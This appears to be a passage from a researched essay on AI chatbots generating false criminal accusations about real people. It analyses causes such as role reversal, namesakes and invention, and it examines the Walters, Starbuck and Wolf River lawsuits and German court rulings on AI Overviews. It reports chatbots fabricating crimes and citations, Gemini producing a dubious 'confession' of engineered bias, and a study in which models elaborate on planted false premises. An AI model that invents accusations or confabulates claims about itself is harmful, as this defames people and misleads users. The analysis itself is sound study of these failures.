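The usual explanation for these cases is that models link a name to the words that often appear near it. Many articles mention Hood alongside "bribery", so a model learns a strong connection between the two. It may learn his role less well, because an article can identify him as the whistleblower once and then use his name ten more times without repeating it. When a user asks about Hood, the model may then fill in the wrong role. Most texts that tie a person closely to a crime are about someone who committed it or is accused of it, so "offender" is the most likely role.

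Suppose that news coverage of fraud closely associates 100 people with it, 80 offenders and 20 whistleblowers. A model has retained the role of half the people in each group. For the other half, it either picks a role at random in the same proportions, 80 to 20, or always picks "offender":

| | Random, in proportion | Always "offender" |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers called offenders | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
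| Offenders called whistleblowers | 8 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Even if the model assigns the roles at random, a whistleblower is four times as likely as an offender to be given the wrong one. But the model then mistakes as many offenders for whistleblowers as whistleblowers for offenders. An offender described as a whistleblower will not call a lawyer, so the public would hear only about the whistleblowers described as offenders.

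The overshadowing experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues support part of this explanation, since "offender" could overshadow "whistleblower" even in a model that had seen the right role in training. The content of the accusations also supports it. Copilot attributed to Bernklau the kinds of crimes he had written about, and Google placed Keene in Butner, the prison that holds Hall. A model inventing a criminal past from nothing would have been very unlikely to name Butner.

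The 2023 case of the American law professor Jonathan Turley looks similar. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment scandal about him, complete with false news citations. Asked the same question, Microsoft's Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's own article about being falsely accused by ChatGPT. The article puts his name beside the accusation, so a program that missed the word "falsely" would treat it as confirmation. But Bing's chatbot also used an OpenAI model, so it might have made up the accusation independently and added the citation afterward.

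*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a text the model has been given, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with its training data or with reality. ChatGPT relied on its training when it accused Hood, so its error was extrinsic. The Overviews about Keene came with a Wikipedia page that did not support them. If the program used that page to write them, the error was intrinsic and shows that a model can confuse the people in a source even when it is given the right one.

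Expectations may not explain the Keene case. The program might simply have swapped Keene and Hall, who both appear as prisoners in the same texts. If so, it should describe Hall as a former FBI informant about as often as it describes Keene as a murderer. If expectations about usual roles caused the error, the program should mistake informants for offenders more often than the reverse. Nobody has reported an Overview that mistook Hall for the informant, but it is unclear who would have complained about one.

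Some research on retelling is evidence against a general tendency for models to make people seem guilty. When the models Park and colleagues tested changed who did what to whom, they usually reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. In the repeated translations by Mohamed and colleagues, the party at fault became the injured party. But these models had the whole article to work from, and the explanation based on usual roles applies best when a model has retained a name and a crime but not the other details.

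The explanation also predicts mistakes that flatter people. Most names in articles about a scientific prize belong to winners, so a model should sometimes misidentify a jury member, or a journalist who often covers the prize, as a winner. Claude made a similar mistake when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper in his field that he did not write. If such errors turn out to be as common as damaging ones, models are just assigning people the usual role in such articles and have no special tendency to incriminate them.

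### Namesakes

Other false accusations come from confusing two people with no connection to each other. In 2023, Bing produced a summary that confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) quotes the summary, which introduces Battle as "The Aerospace Professor" and continues, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison." The educator sued Microsoft in July 2023, and the court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never lead to a published decision about the summary.

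The program joined the two biographies with "however", which marks what follows as unexpected, and people don't expect an aerospace professor to have levied war against the United States. The falsehood in this case came from the similarity of the names, and fit with expectation played no apparent role.

In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, after a Google AI Overview attributed to him the sexual offense convictions of another man with the same last name. The First Nation apologized to MacIsaac. He sued Google, but the suit was discontinued in July 2026. The organizers believed the claim even though little about a fiddler suggests a record of sexual offenses. Mercier's point that people can accept an implausible claim from a source they trust seems to apply here, because people are used to relying on Google.

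People made this mistake long before chatbots. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* mentions David Mayer, a theater historian who was confused on terrorist watch lists with a militant who sometimes used that name. He may be the David Mayer whose name ChatGPT's filter blocked for a time.

### A father in Trondheim

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It generated an answer in which he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen has never faced any such accusation. But he does have three sons, and the answer also named his hometown correctly. He complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people's names, and it no longer produced the story.

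No known article connects Holmen with a killing, so a misread role can't explain ChatGPT's answer. No namesake has turned up either. ChatGPT may have learned the details about his family from some text that mentioned him. It may also have guessed them. Trondheim is a likely guess because it is one of Norway's largest cities. When ChatGPT invents stories about many people, a few will match the facts by chance, and those are the ones that frighten people enough to complain.

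Nothing about Holmen made him a likely murderer, so the expectation of a crime may have come from the question. People write "Who is this man?" mostly about someone who has been in the news, and a private person with an ordinary job often gets into the news through a crime or a tragedy. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could check it by asking the model about several thousand made-up Norwegian names and counting how many answers involve a crime.

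### Accusations that became findings

Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X in 2026 over a different kind of error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud in selling crypto tokens and of selling them without registration. A court ruled against him on the registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he then settled without admitting them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the companies' chatbots told users that a federal court had found he committed fraud. The chatbots got his role and the subject of the case right but turned an allegation into a ruling, as summaries often do when they drop words such as "police said."

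| Person and product | True link to the crime | False claim | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, ChatGPT | Exposed the bribery | Went to jail for it | Role reversed |
| Bernklau, Copilot | Reported on trials | Committed such crimes himself | Role reversed |
| Keene, AI Overviews | Informed on a suspected killer | Serving life for murder | Role reversed, or swapped with Hall |
| Keene, AI Overviews | Had a drug conviction | Dealt in guns | Embellishment that fits the conviction |
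| Turley, Bing | Wrote about a false accusation | Harassed someone | Denial read as confirmation, or repeated invention |
| Battle, Bing | None | Convicted of seditious conspiracy | Namesake |
| MacIsaac, AI Overviews | None | Convicted of sexual offenses | Shared last name |
| Holmen, ChatGPT | None | Murdered two of his sons | Invention around correct details |
| Grybniak, Google and X | Accused of fraud, never found liable for it | A court found that he committed fraud | Overstated source |

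Every entry in the last column is an inference. None of the companies has publicly explained how its program produced the statement, and someone who sees only the output can't rule out that two causes combined. The evidence is strongest for Battle, where the prison sentence belongs to an identifiable namesake, and weakest for Holmen.

### The cases nobody hears about

A third of the cases in this table reverse somebody's role, but the proportion among all false accusations may be different. An error becomes a known case only if someone sees it, recognizes it as false, finds it damaging enough to act on and gets a journalist or a court to take notice. Hood heard about the false claims against him from members of the public, MacIsaac learned of his when a booking was cancelled, and Bernklau and Holmen found theirs because they happened to look themselves up. Someone who loses a job because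 of a false answer may never learn why.

Most of the people in the table could also attract publicity more easily than the average person. Hood was a mayor, Bernklau a journalist, Keene the subject of a television series, MacIsaac a well-known musician and Turley a newspaper columnist. If a chatbot made the same error about a hospital clerk who once reported a thieving colleague, the public might never hear about it. Newspapers also probably overreport role reversals relative to other errors, because a whistleblower falsely called a criminal makes a better story than a plumber falsely called one.

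Suppose one falsely accused person in ten learns of the accusation, one in five of those complains publicly, and the press covers one complaint in twenty. Then one error in 1,000 becomes a known case, and ten known cases would imply 10,000 errors. If the fractions are instead a half, a half and a fifth, one error in 20 becomes known, and the same ten cases imply 200 errors. Nobody knows the real fractions. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often people asked about someone and got a correct answer, and only the companies could supply that number.

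Larger collections have the same weakness. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one media article. They describe these as publicly reported incidents and use them to study how organizations respond. More entries would not help estimate the rate, because they too would include only incidents that were publicly reported. Lawsuits are even rarer. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh counted Grybniak's two as only the eighth and ninth US lawsuits over defamatory AI output.

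To measure how often models reverse roles, researchers would have to choose the people before seeing any errors. They could take several hundred closed criminal cases, list everyone named repeatedly in the news coverage, and record each person's role from the court records. They would then ask a model for each person's role, once from memory and once with the articles supplied, and count the mistakes in both directions. Matching whistleblowers and offenders by how often the press mentioned them would keep differences in fame from distorting the comparison. The list would include whistleblowers who have never asked a chatbot about themselves, as well as any offenders whom the model wrongly described as whistleblowers.

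## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person can sue without knowing how often such errors happen. They have to show that this one statement meets the legal definition of defamation. In the United States, the statement's plausibility matters to two parts of that definition, and can help their case on one and hurt it on the other.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

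State defamation laws are broadly similar. A defamation claim in Delaware has five elements, which Judge Adams of the state's Superior Court lists in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The statement must be defamatory, roughly meaning that it would damage someone's reputation. The defendant must have published it, which requires only that it reached someone other than the person it describes. It must refer to the plaintiff, the recipient must have understood its defamatory character, and the plaintiff must have suffered an injury.

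The defendant must also be at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil claims require. A federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer explain why it doesn't protect a company from liability for text that its own AI generates.

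Plausibility first matters when a court asks whether a statement is one of fact. Georgia's test, quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), is whether people could have "reasonably understood" the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The claim that Edmund Tarrowby embezzled money easily passes this test.

Plausibility also matters when a public figure tries to prove actual malice. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a Senate candidate who had read false statements about a local law officer in a broadcast, because nothing showed he had been aware that they were probably false. Middle Tennessee State University's *St. Amant v. Thompson* explains that reckless disregard requires that the defendant actually doubted the statement's truth. Few defendants admit to such doubts, so the justices described circumstances that would make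 a claim of good faith hard to believe. The defendant may have invented the story, relied entirely on an anonymous phone call, or circulated a story "so inherently improbable that only a reckless man" would have done so.

| Statement about Tarrowby | Could a reasonable reader take it as fact? | Does its content suggest that the publisher doubted it? |
|---|---|---|
| He embezzled from his employer | Yes | No |
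| He has a conviction for poaching sturgeon | Probably | A little |
| He is a sturgeon | No | Yes |

The last statement is the best evidence of recklessness and would lose in court anyway, because nobody would take it as fact.

The conflict is less severe than the table suggests, because a publisher may know things that readers don't. An editor who had just seen a clean audit of the furniture company would have good reason to doubt the embezzlement story, however likely it sounded to everyone else. A plaintiff can therefore prove actual malice even when the falsehood is very plausible, by showing what the publisher knew.

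The plaintiff has to show that the people in the company who were responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or doubted it. With a chatbot, usually nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so even an absurd answer can't have made anyone there doubt it in advance. A plaintiff can argue instead that the company released a program it knew would make things up, or that it learned of the specific problem and let it continue. Mark Walters tried the first argument against OpenAI, and Robby Starbuck is relying heavily on the second against Google.

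### A lawsuit summary with an invented defendant

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT summarized a different case instead. Its summary, quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), described a complaint against Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from" the foundation, though nobody had accused him of this.

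A stranger might well have believed the accusation, since organizations do sometimes sue people for taking their money. Riehl had much more reason to doubt it. He sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, so he would probably have heard about such a suit. The law professor Eric Goldman lists other reasons in a blog post, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things, he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and the training data for the version he was using ended before the real lawsuit began. Within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

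Walters sued in June 2023. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

She first found that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact and Riehl himself had not believed it. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. It would apply to few other readers if it depends on what Riehl knew about the foundation and the lawsuit. If the disclaimers were enough, it would apply to almost every ChatGPT user, and Goldman points out that lawsuits of this kind would then be pointless.

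A general disclaimer does little to help a reader judge any particular statement. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Tarrowby is an embezzler, and would normally give a chatbot's accusation a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise the probability to 0.69. If a warning about mistakes leads her to reduce the ratio to 4, the probability still rises to 0.5, and she still won't hire him to keep her books. As with the illusory truth effect, information about the specific statement helps more than a general warning. Riehl had some information of this kind. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the answer itself contained contradictions and other "red flags."

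Judge Cason also found no fault by OpenAI. Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. She replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, any company that operated a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

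Walters argued that OpenAI's disclaimers were evidence of actual malice. In a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he said it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information, since OpenAI kept telling users that its answers were unreliable. But OpenAI could know that some answers were false without knowing that this one was, just as a newspaper that prints corrections every week knows it makes mistakes without knowing in advance which stories contain them. The comparison is imperfect, because a newspaper has someone who can check a story before it appears, but Walters presented no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. He also did not rebut the company's expert, who called its efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading. Goldman objects to that measure because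 OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will nearly always meet it.

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. The law sometimes presumes damages without proof, but here Walters would have had to prove actual malice.

*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the result. It argues that if a journalist copies a chatbot's falsehood into a newspaper, it makes sense for the victim to have a better chance of winning a suit against the newspaper than against the AI company. That is reasonable for journalists, whose job includes checking facts, but it doesn't help Tarrowby if an employer reads the falsehood, tells nobody and hires someone else.

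### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs. Fortune reports that he learned of a problem with Meta's chatbot in August 2024, during a campaign against the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, when an unhappy dealership posted a screenshot. He later sued Meta over the chatbot's claims, including one that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Meta settled four months after he sued. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he also took an advisory role with Meta.

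He sued Google on October 22, 2025. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) lists 22 statements that Google's AI programs generated about him between August 14 and October 17 of that year. Starbuck denies them all, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject of the false statement | Number |
|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct or assault | 9 |
| Other abuse, stalking or harassment | 5 |
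| Taking part in the January 6 riot | 4 |
| Other (a shooting, an assault conviction, danger to children, a false claim of military service) | 4 |

The claim that Starbuck was at the Capitol riot is the clearest example of a falsehood that fits expectations. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day, but many people would easily believe that a conservative activist had been there. Programs from two companies generated the claim, but because it is so expected, this is little evidence that one program got it from the other. Other generated statements fit no obvious expectation, such as one that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg in a dispute over a parking space.

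The list is weak evidence of what the programs would have written unprompted. Some of the statements answered questions that already contained the accusation, such as whether anyone had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, or how many victims he had. As with the made-up lawsuit in the Apertus safety test, the program only had to accept the premise. The complaint does not give most of the questions that led to the other statements.

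The answers supported their claims with invented accusers and articles, including one article attributed to a real *Wall Street Journal* reporter. One answer also gave the correct name of Starbuck's wife. A headline with a reporter's name probably makes a claim more believable to readers who don't click the link, much as the policeman did in the Orléans rumor. Readers who clicked often found a dead link or a general news page.

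### A ruling about what is possible

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Judge Adams denied the request on July 24, 2026.

At this stage there is no evidence for a judge to weigh. Judge Adams had to accept the facts that Starbuck alleged, draw reasonable inferences in his favor, and ask whether he could conceivably win. Delaware requires only something close to possibility, and Volokh and Bambauer describe its rules as unusually permissive. This standard explains most of what the judge decided. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which they place somewhere between possible and probable. James Keene's surviving claims against Google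 had to meet that stricter standard.

Google's first objection was that Starbuck had not shown who received the 22 statements. He had described two people. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, until a member found an AI-generated biography that mentioned assault allegations. The woman asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" The other was a stranger who had read something on Google AI that led him to think Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. The judge did not require Starbuck to name them. Starbuck also alleged that the statements had reached his children, his colleagues and about 2.8 million other users, a figure that came from the chatbot. The judge reasoned that some of those people could have received some of the 22 statements.

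Google also relied on the Walters decision to argue that a plaintiff must show that a recipient believed the falsehood. Delaware law requires a plaintiff to prove only that a third party would understand that the statement was defamatory. Someone can understand that "Tarrowby is an embezzler" is an attack on his character without believing it. Judge Adams added that the two people who approached Starbuck had at least not dismissed what they read.

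A good argument for Georgia's approach is that a lie nobody believes does little harm to a reputation. But people can partly believe a lie. The woman from the mothers' group didn't know whether the allegations were true, and a group whose members are that unsure might easily decide to support somebody else.

The judge also declined to consider Google's disclaimers. Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit, so she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or which users had seen them. Judge Cason had evidence on all of this in Walters, the Georgia case. The disclaimers could still defeat some or all of Starbuck's claims later.

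The most important allegation for actual malice is that Google knew its models were making false statements about Starbuck. In December 2023, he complained publicly on X that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day and tried to help, but in February 2024 she wrote to him that she had not succeeded and had resigned. His lawyers wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second letter.

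Neither side gave the court the letters, so the judge didn't know which falsehoods they identified. If they listed the same accusations that appeared later, and reached people who could have acted, they would be strong evidence. If they covered only what Bard had written in 2023, they would show that Google knew its programs were producing falsehoods about Starbuck, but not that it knew about these particular claims. Judge Adams found it sufficient that the first was possible. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but the judge knew of no binding decision that required him to do so. A company can take at least some action, as OpenAI did when it filtered Brian Hood's name.

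The last dispute was over injury. Delaware presumes damage for some especially serious accusations, but Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not. The judge did not have to choose which state's law to apply, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that someone might attack his family.

None of this decides whether Google defamed Starbuck. Walters also got past a request to dismiss, and he lost 16 months later. Google assumed for its request to dismiss that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's can succeed. Starbuck will have to find the two people who approached him, which his lawyer told the court was "probably our problem." He will also need clear and convincing evidence of what particular Google employees knew.

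### Can a chatbot confess?

The strangest evidence in the complaint is text the chatbots generated about themselves. On September 9, 2025, Gemini generated a statement that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. Further output attributed this to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Gemini also generated the claims that it had delivered false information about him to 2,843,917 users and, later, that it was disclosing all this in the hope of exposing Google's behavior.

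If these statements are true, Starbuck has nearly won. But there are good reasons to suspect that they are hallucinations too. When someone has spent a long time asking a chatbot why it keeps lying about him, a confession is a likely response, and programs that turn against their corrupt makers are familiar from fiction. The confession also matches what Starbuck already suspected. If it is false, it is a schema-consistent falsehood about Google, produced in the same way as the falsehoods about him.

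In one example from the complaint, Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had ever lied about him. The answer was that it had, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologized to him. According to Starbuck, Google had done neither. By his account, then, this confession included an invented event that a person in his position might have expected or wanted.

The number of users is also suspicious. Gemini could have reported it accurately only with access to records of other people's conversations and a way to identify which answers about Starbuck were false. A model can easily produce a seven-digit figure without a count, even though the precision suggests one. Starbuck presents the figure as the total on the day he sued, but it appears in the complaint among answers from six weeks earlier, and a real total would probably have grown in that time.

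Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe both that the program constantly produces falsehoods about him and that its output here was true. Google also suggested that manipulative questions had produced the output describing Gemini as biased. Judge Adams answered that accepting the objection would mean inferring that the program's output was never true, and at this stage she could draw inferences only in Starbuck's favor. It was possible that Gemini tracks its users, counted correctly, and can examine its own design. She called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but would not disregard it before either side had gathered evidence.

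Her answer is logically sound, since a source that lies about one thing can be right about another. The confession's strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Google built its model to defame political opponents. Suppose also that, under this sort of questioning, a model built that way would produce a confession 60 percent of the time, and an ordinary model 50 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.2, and the confession raises the probability from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. The judge's standard requires only that the probability be above zero.

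Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, used the judge's word "sensational" for this way of proving actual malice, and asked in his subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker." When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh called the confessions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) and doubted that a program's statements about the facts or the law are evidence of either. He took the rest of the complaint more seriously, above all the allegation that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements while the programs kept generating them. But he said the statements must have reached people who might have been deceived. People who already knew about the hallucinations and were only investigating them would be in the same position as Riehl.

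Starbuck has slightly better evidence of bias than the confession. He alleges that Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused to do the same for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, which at least compares the program's responses in two cases. But one pair of requests can't show that anyone designed the difference, and the program may have refused because Ocasio-Cortez is far more famous. A proper test would make identical requests about many politicians and activists from both parties, matched for fame. Google can check the number of recipients in whatever records it keeps, without an experiment.

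### Customers who cancelled

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, can point to people who apparently acted on the falsehood. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers explained that they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company blames Google's AI Overviews and alleges that none of the web pages they cited contained the claim.

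Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who had read that the company used high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The chief executive told the customer that this was false, but the customer still ended the $150,000 contract.

That reaction is easy to understand. The accusation fits a common suspicion about companies that sell expensive home improvements, and the chief executive's denial is weak evidence because a dishonest company would issue one too. Suppose the customer first thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the attorney general has sued Wolf River, and gives Google's statement a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability rises to 29 percent. If an innocent company would always deny the charge and a guilty one would deny it 90 percent of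 the time, the denial lowers the probability only to 27 percent. The customer still thinks the accusation is probably false, but few people would sign a $150,000 contract if they thought there was a 27 percent chance that the state was suing the contractor for fraud.

Judge Cason's reasoning would work poorly in this customer's case. If a statement has a defamatory meaning only when the reader believes it, Google could argue that a customer who thought the statement was probably false had not been misled, even though the company lost the contract because of it. Delaware's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the customer believed.

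Wolf River told Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The 2024 loss equals about 165 contracts of $150,000. To recover that much, the company will have to show how many customers left because of the AI Overviews rather than price, second thoughts or a competitor's offer. Volokh still considers its case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because it has evidence of financial loss and does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it may only have to prove negligence, and the plausibility of the accusation would no longer count against it on the question of fault.

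The case has not yet reached any of these questions. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, and Wolf River objected that the move came too late. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan agreed and sent the case back to the Minnesota state court where it began. Google had 30 days to move the case after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake, and it had received the letter claiming $24.7 million with the lawsuit in March.

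## The Munich ruling on AI Overviews and European accuracy complaints

On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop displaying a series of accusations against a German publisher in AI Overviews. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The publisher did not have to prove what Google's employees knew, whereas Robby Starbuck must do so to win his case in Delaware.

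The publisher sells books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche," German for a scam. The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overview shown for that search on January 20, 2026. It began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices," misspelling GeraMond, one of the publisher's brands. It then described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview also began with "Yes." It also mentioned unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

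Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publisher. Subscription traps are easy to believe of a business that sells magazines, but invoices for things like business listings are a stranger accusation. Like the prison in Butner in the overview about James Keene, this odd detail suggests where the accusation came from. A program that was only filling in what people expect of a magazine publisher would probably have left it out. The second overview also gave a similar company name as another name for the shop, so the program had probably merged different businesses.

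The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

### Whose statement is it?

LG München I notes that under German law, a court can order someone to stop infringing another's rights even if they were not at fault. But it matters whether Google infringed the publisher's rights itself or only helped someone else do so. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that a search engine listing other people's pages has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that an AI Overview is just another way of displaying search results.

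The Munich judges disagreed. They reasoned that the overview had its own wording and headings and included advice. Google had introduced the program, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with other companies. If Google were not responsible for these claims, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the law firm had written nothing about it.

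The missing source is the most persuasive of these reasons. Google's control over the algorithms is a weaker one, because Google also controls the algorithm that ranks ordinary links, and the 2018 decision protects that ranking. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but thinks the court's theory of liability is not ordinary.

Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users to people who read only the front page of a magazine. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is responsible for it, whatever the article inside adds. The judges also pointed out that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

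The 2018 decision had assumed that a search engine can't investigate other people's websites. The Munich judges said that Google can compare the text of its own overview with the pages it used. That comparison would have revealed the false connection between the companies, but it would not reveal a falsehood that the program copied from one of the pages.

The judges also said a court might consider limiting Google's liability by requiring it to check a statement only after someone complains about it. They did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained. Such a rule would work worst for plausible falsehoods, since a customer who believes a shop is a scam will probably buy elsewhere without telling anyone.

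### What the publisher had to prove

The court did not find that everything it banned was false. It sorted the accusations into facts and opinions, and for each fact it asked which side had to prove its case:

| Accusation | The court's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has connections with the other companies | A sworn statement denied it, and Google offered no real evidence against this | Banned |
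| Is known for dubious practices and lures people into subscription traps | Opinions without a true factual basis | Banned |
| Sends invoices after phone calls | Came from the article about another company | Banned |
| Demands payment twice, changes names, withholds paid content, ignores letters | Damaging, so Google had to show that it was true, and could not | Banned |
| Works with a debt collection agency | Not damaging enough, so the publisher had to show that it was false, and did not | Allowed |

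Google had cited online reviews with complaints about undelivered subscriptions and poor customer service. The judges answered that nobody had verified these reviews. Some of the complaints may be true, but the publisher did not have to disprove them.

This rule helps protect against plausible accusations. A company can hardly prove that it has never ignored a letter, and most people would easily believe that it had. If the publisher had needed to prove the accusation false, the judges might have decided the matter based on their own expectations about customer service.

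The court treated opinions differently from facts because the German constitution protects even unfounded opinions. But it gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction.

The publisher also objected to the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges said neither overview made that claim, but the January 20 overview reproduced in the judgment ends by warning of a "known scheme" that does this. The judges may have overlooked the sentence, or they may have thought it described the scheme and not the publisher.

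### Google's appeal and a ruling from Berlin

The order is a preliminary injunction, so each side only had to make its facts credible, which is easier than proving them at a full trial. The order took effect without such a trial, and a later decision could reverse it. Google had argued that no order was necessary because the overview had already changed. The judges replied that the program gives different answers to the same search, so the accusations could return.

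Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes Google's statement that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. The article notes that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two.

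Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who is responsible for an overview. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin judges held that Google does not present such answers as its own content. They wrote that a reasonably attentive user understands that the program is summarizing search results and does not expect Google to create anything.

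The two rulings differ partly because the cases were different. The perfume company relied on trademark law, where the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and it did not complain that the program had invented anything. A higher court could accept both results by holding Google responsible only for what its program adds to the sources.

But the judges also disagreed about what ordinary users think, and neither judgment cites a survey. Researchers could settle this by showing people an overview containing a claim that none of its links support, then asking them who made the claim and whether they would check it. The Berlin judges wrote that an answer's content depends only on what other people have published. The Munich overview is a counterexample, because no linked page connected the publisher with the other companies.

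### How a question can supply the answer

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner found that people tend to assume that someone who asks a leading question has a reason for it. People may make the same assumption when a search engine suggests the word "scam." A customer who only wanted to find the shop begins to wonder about it, accepts the suggestion and reads the answer "Yes." She now seems to have two independent warnings, but the answer was a response to the suggestion.

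The question could affect the answer in two ways. First, a search for "scam" favors pages that contain the word, and these are mostly about businesses that somebody has accused. A satisfied customer of the shop has little reason to use it. Second, the model answers a question that already contains the accusation, using pages full of similar accusations. The judgment does not establish that this produced the Munich overview, but Google could test it by running the same search with "opening hours" in place of "scam."

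Research on medical questions suggests that models can readily accept a false premise. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave six models 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test. The models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. An instruction designed to prevent this lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53 to 23 percent.

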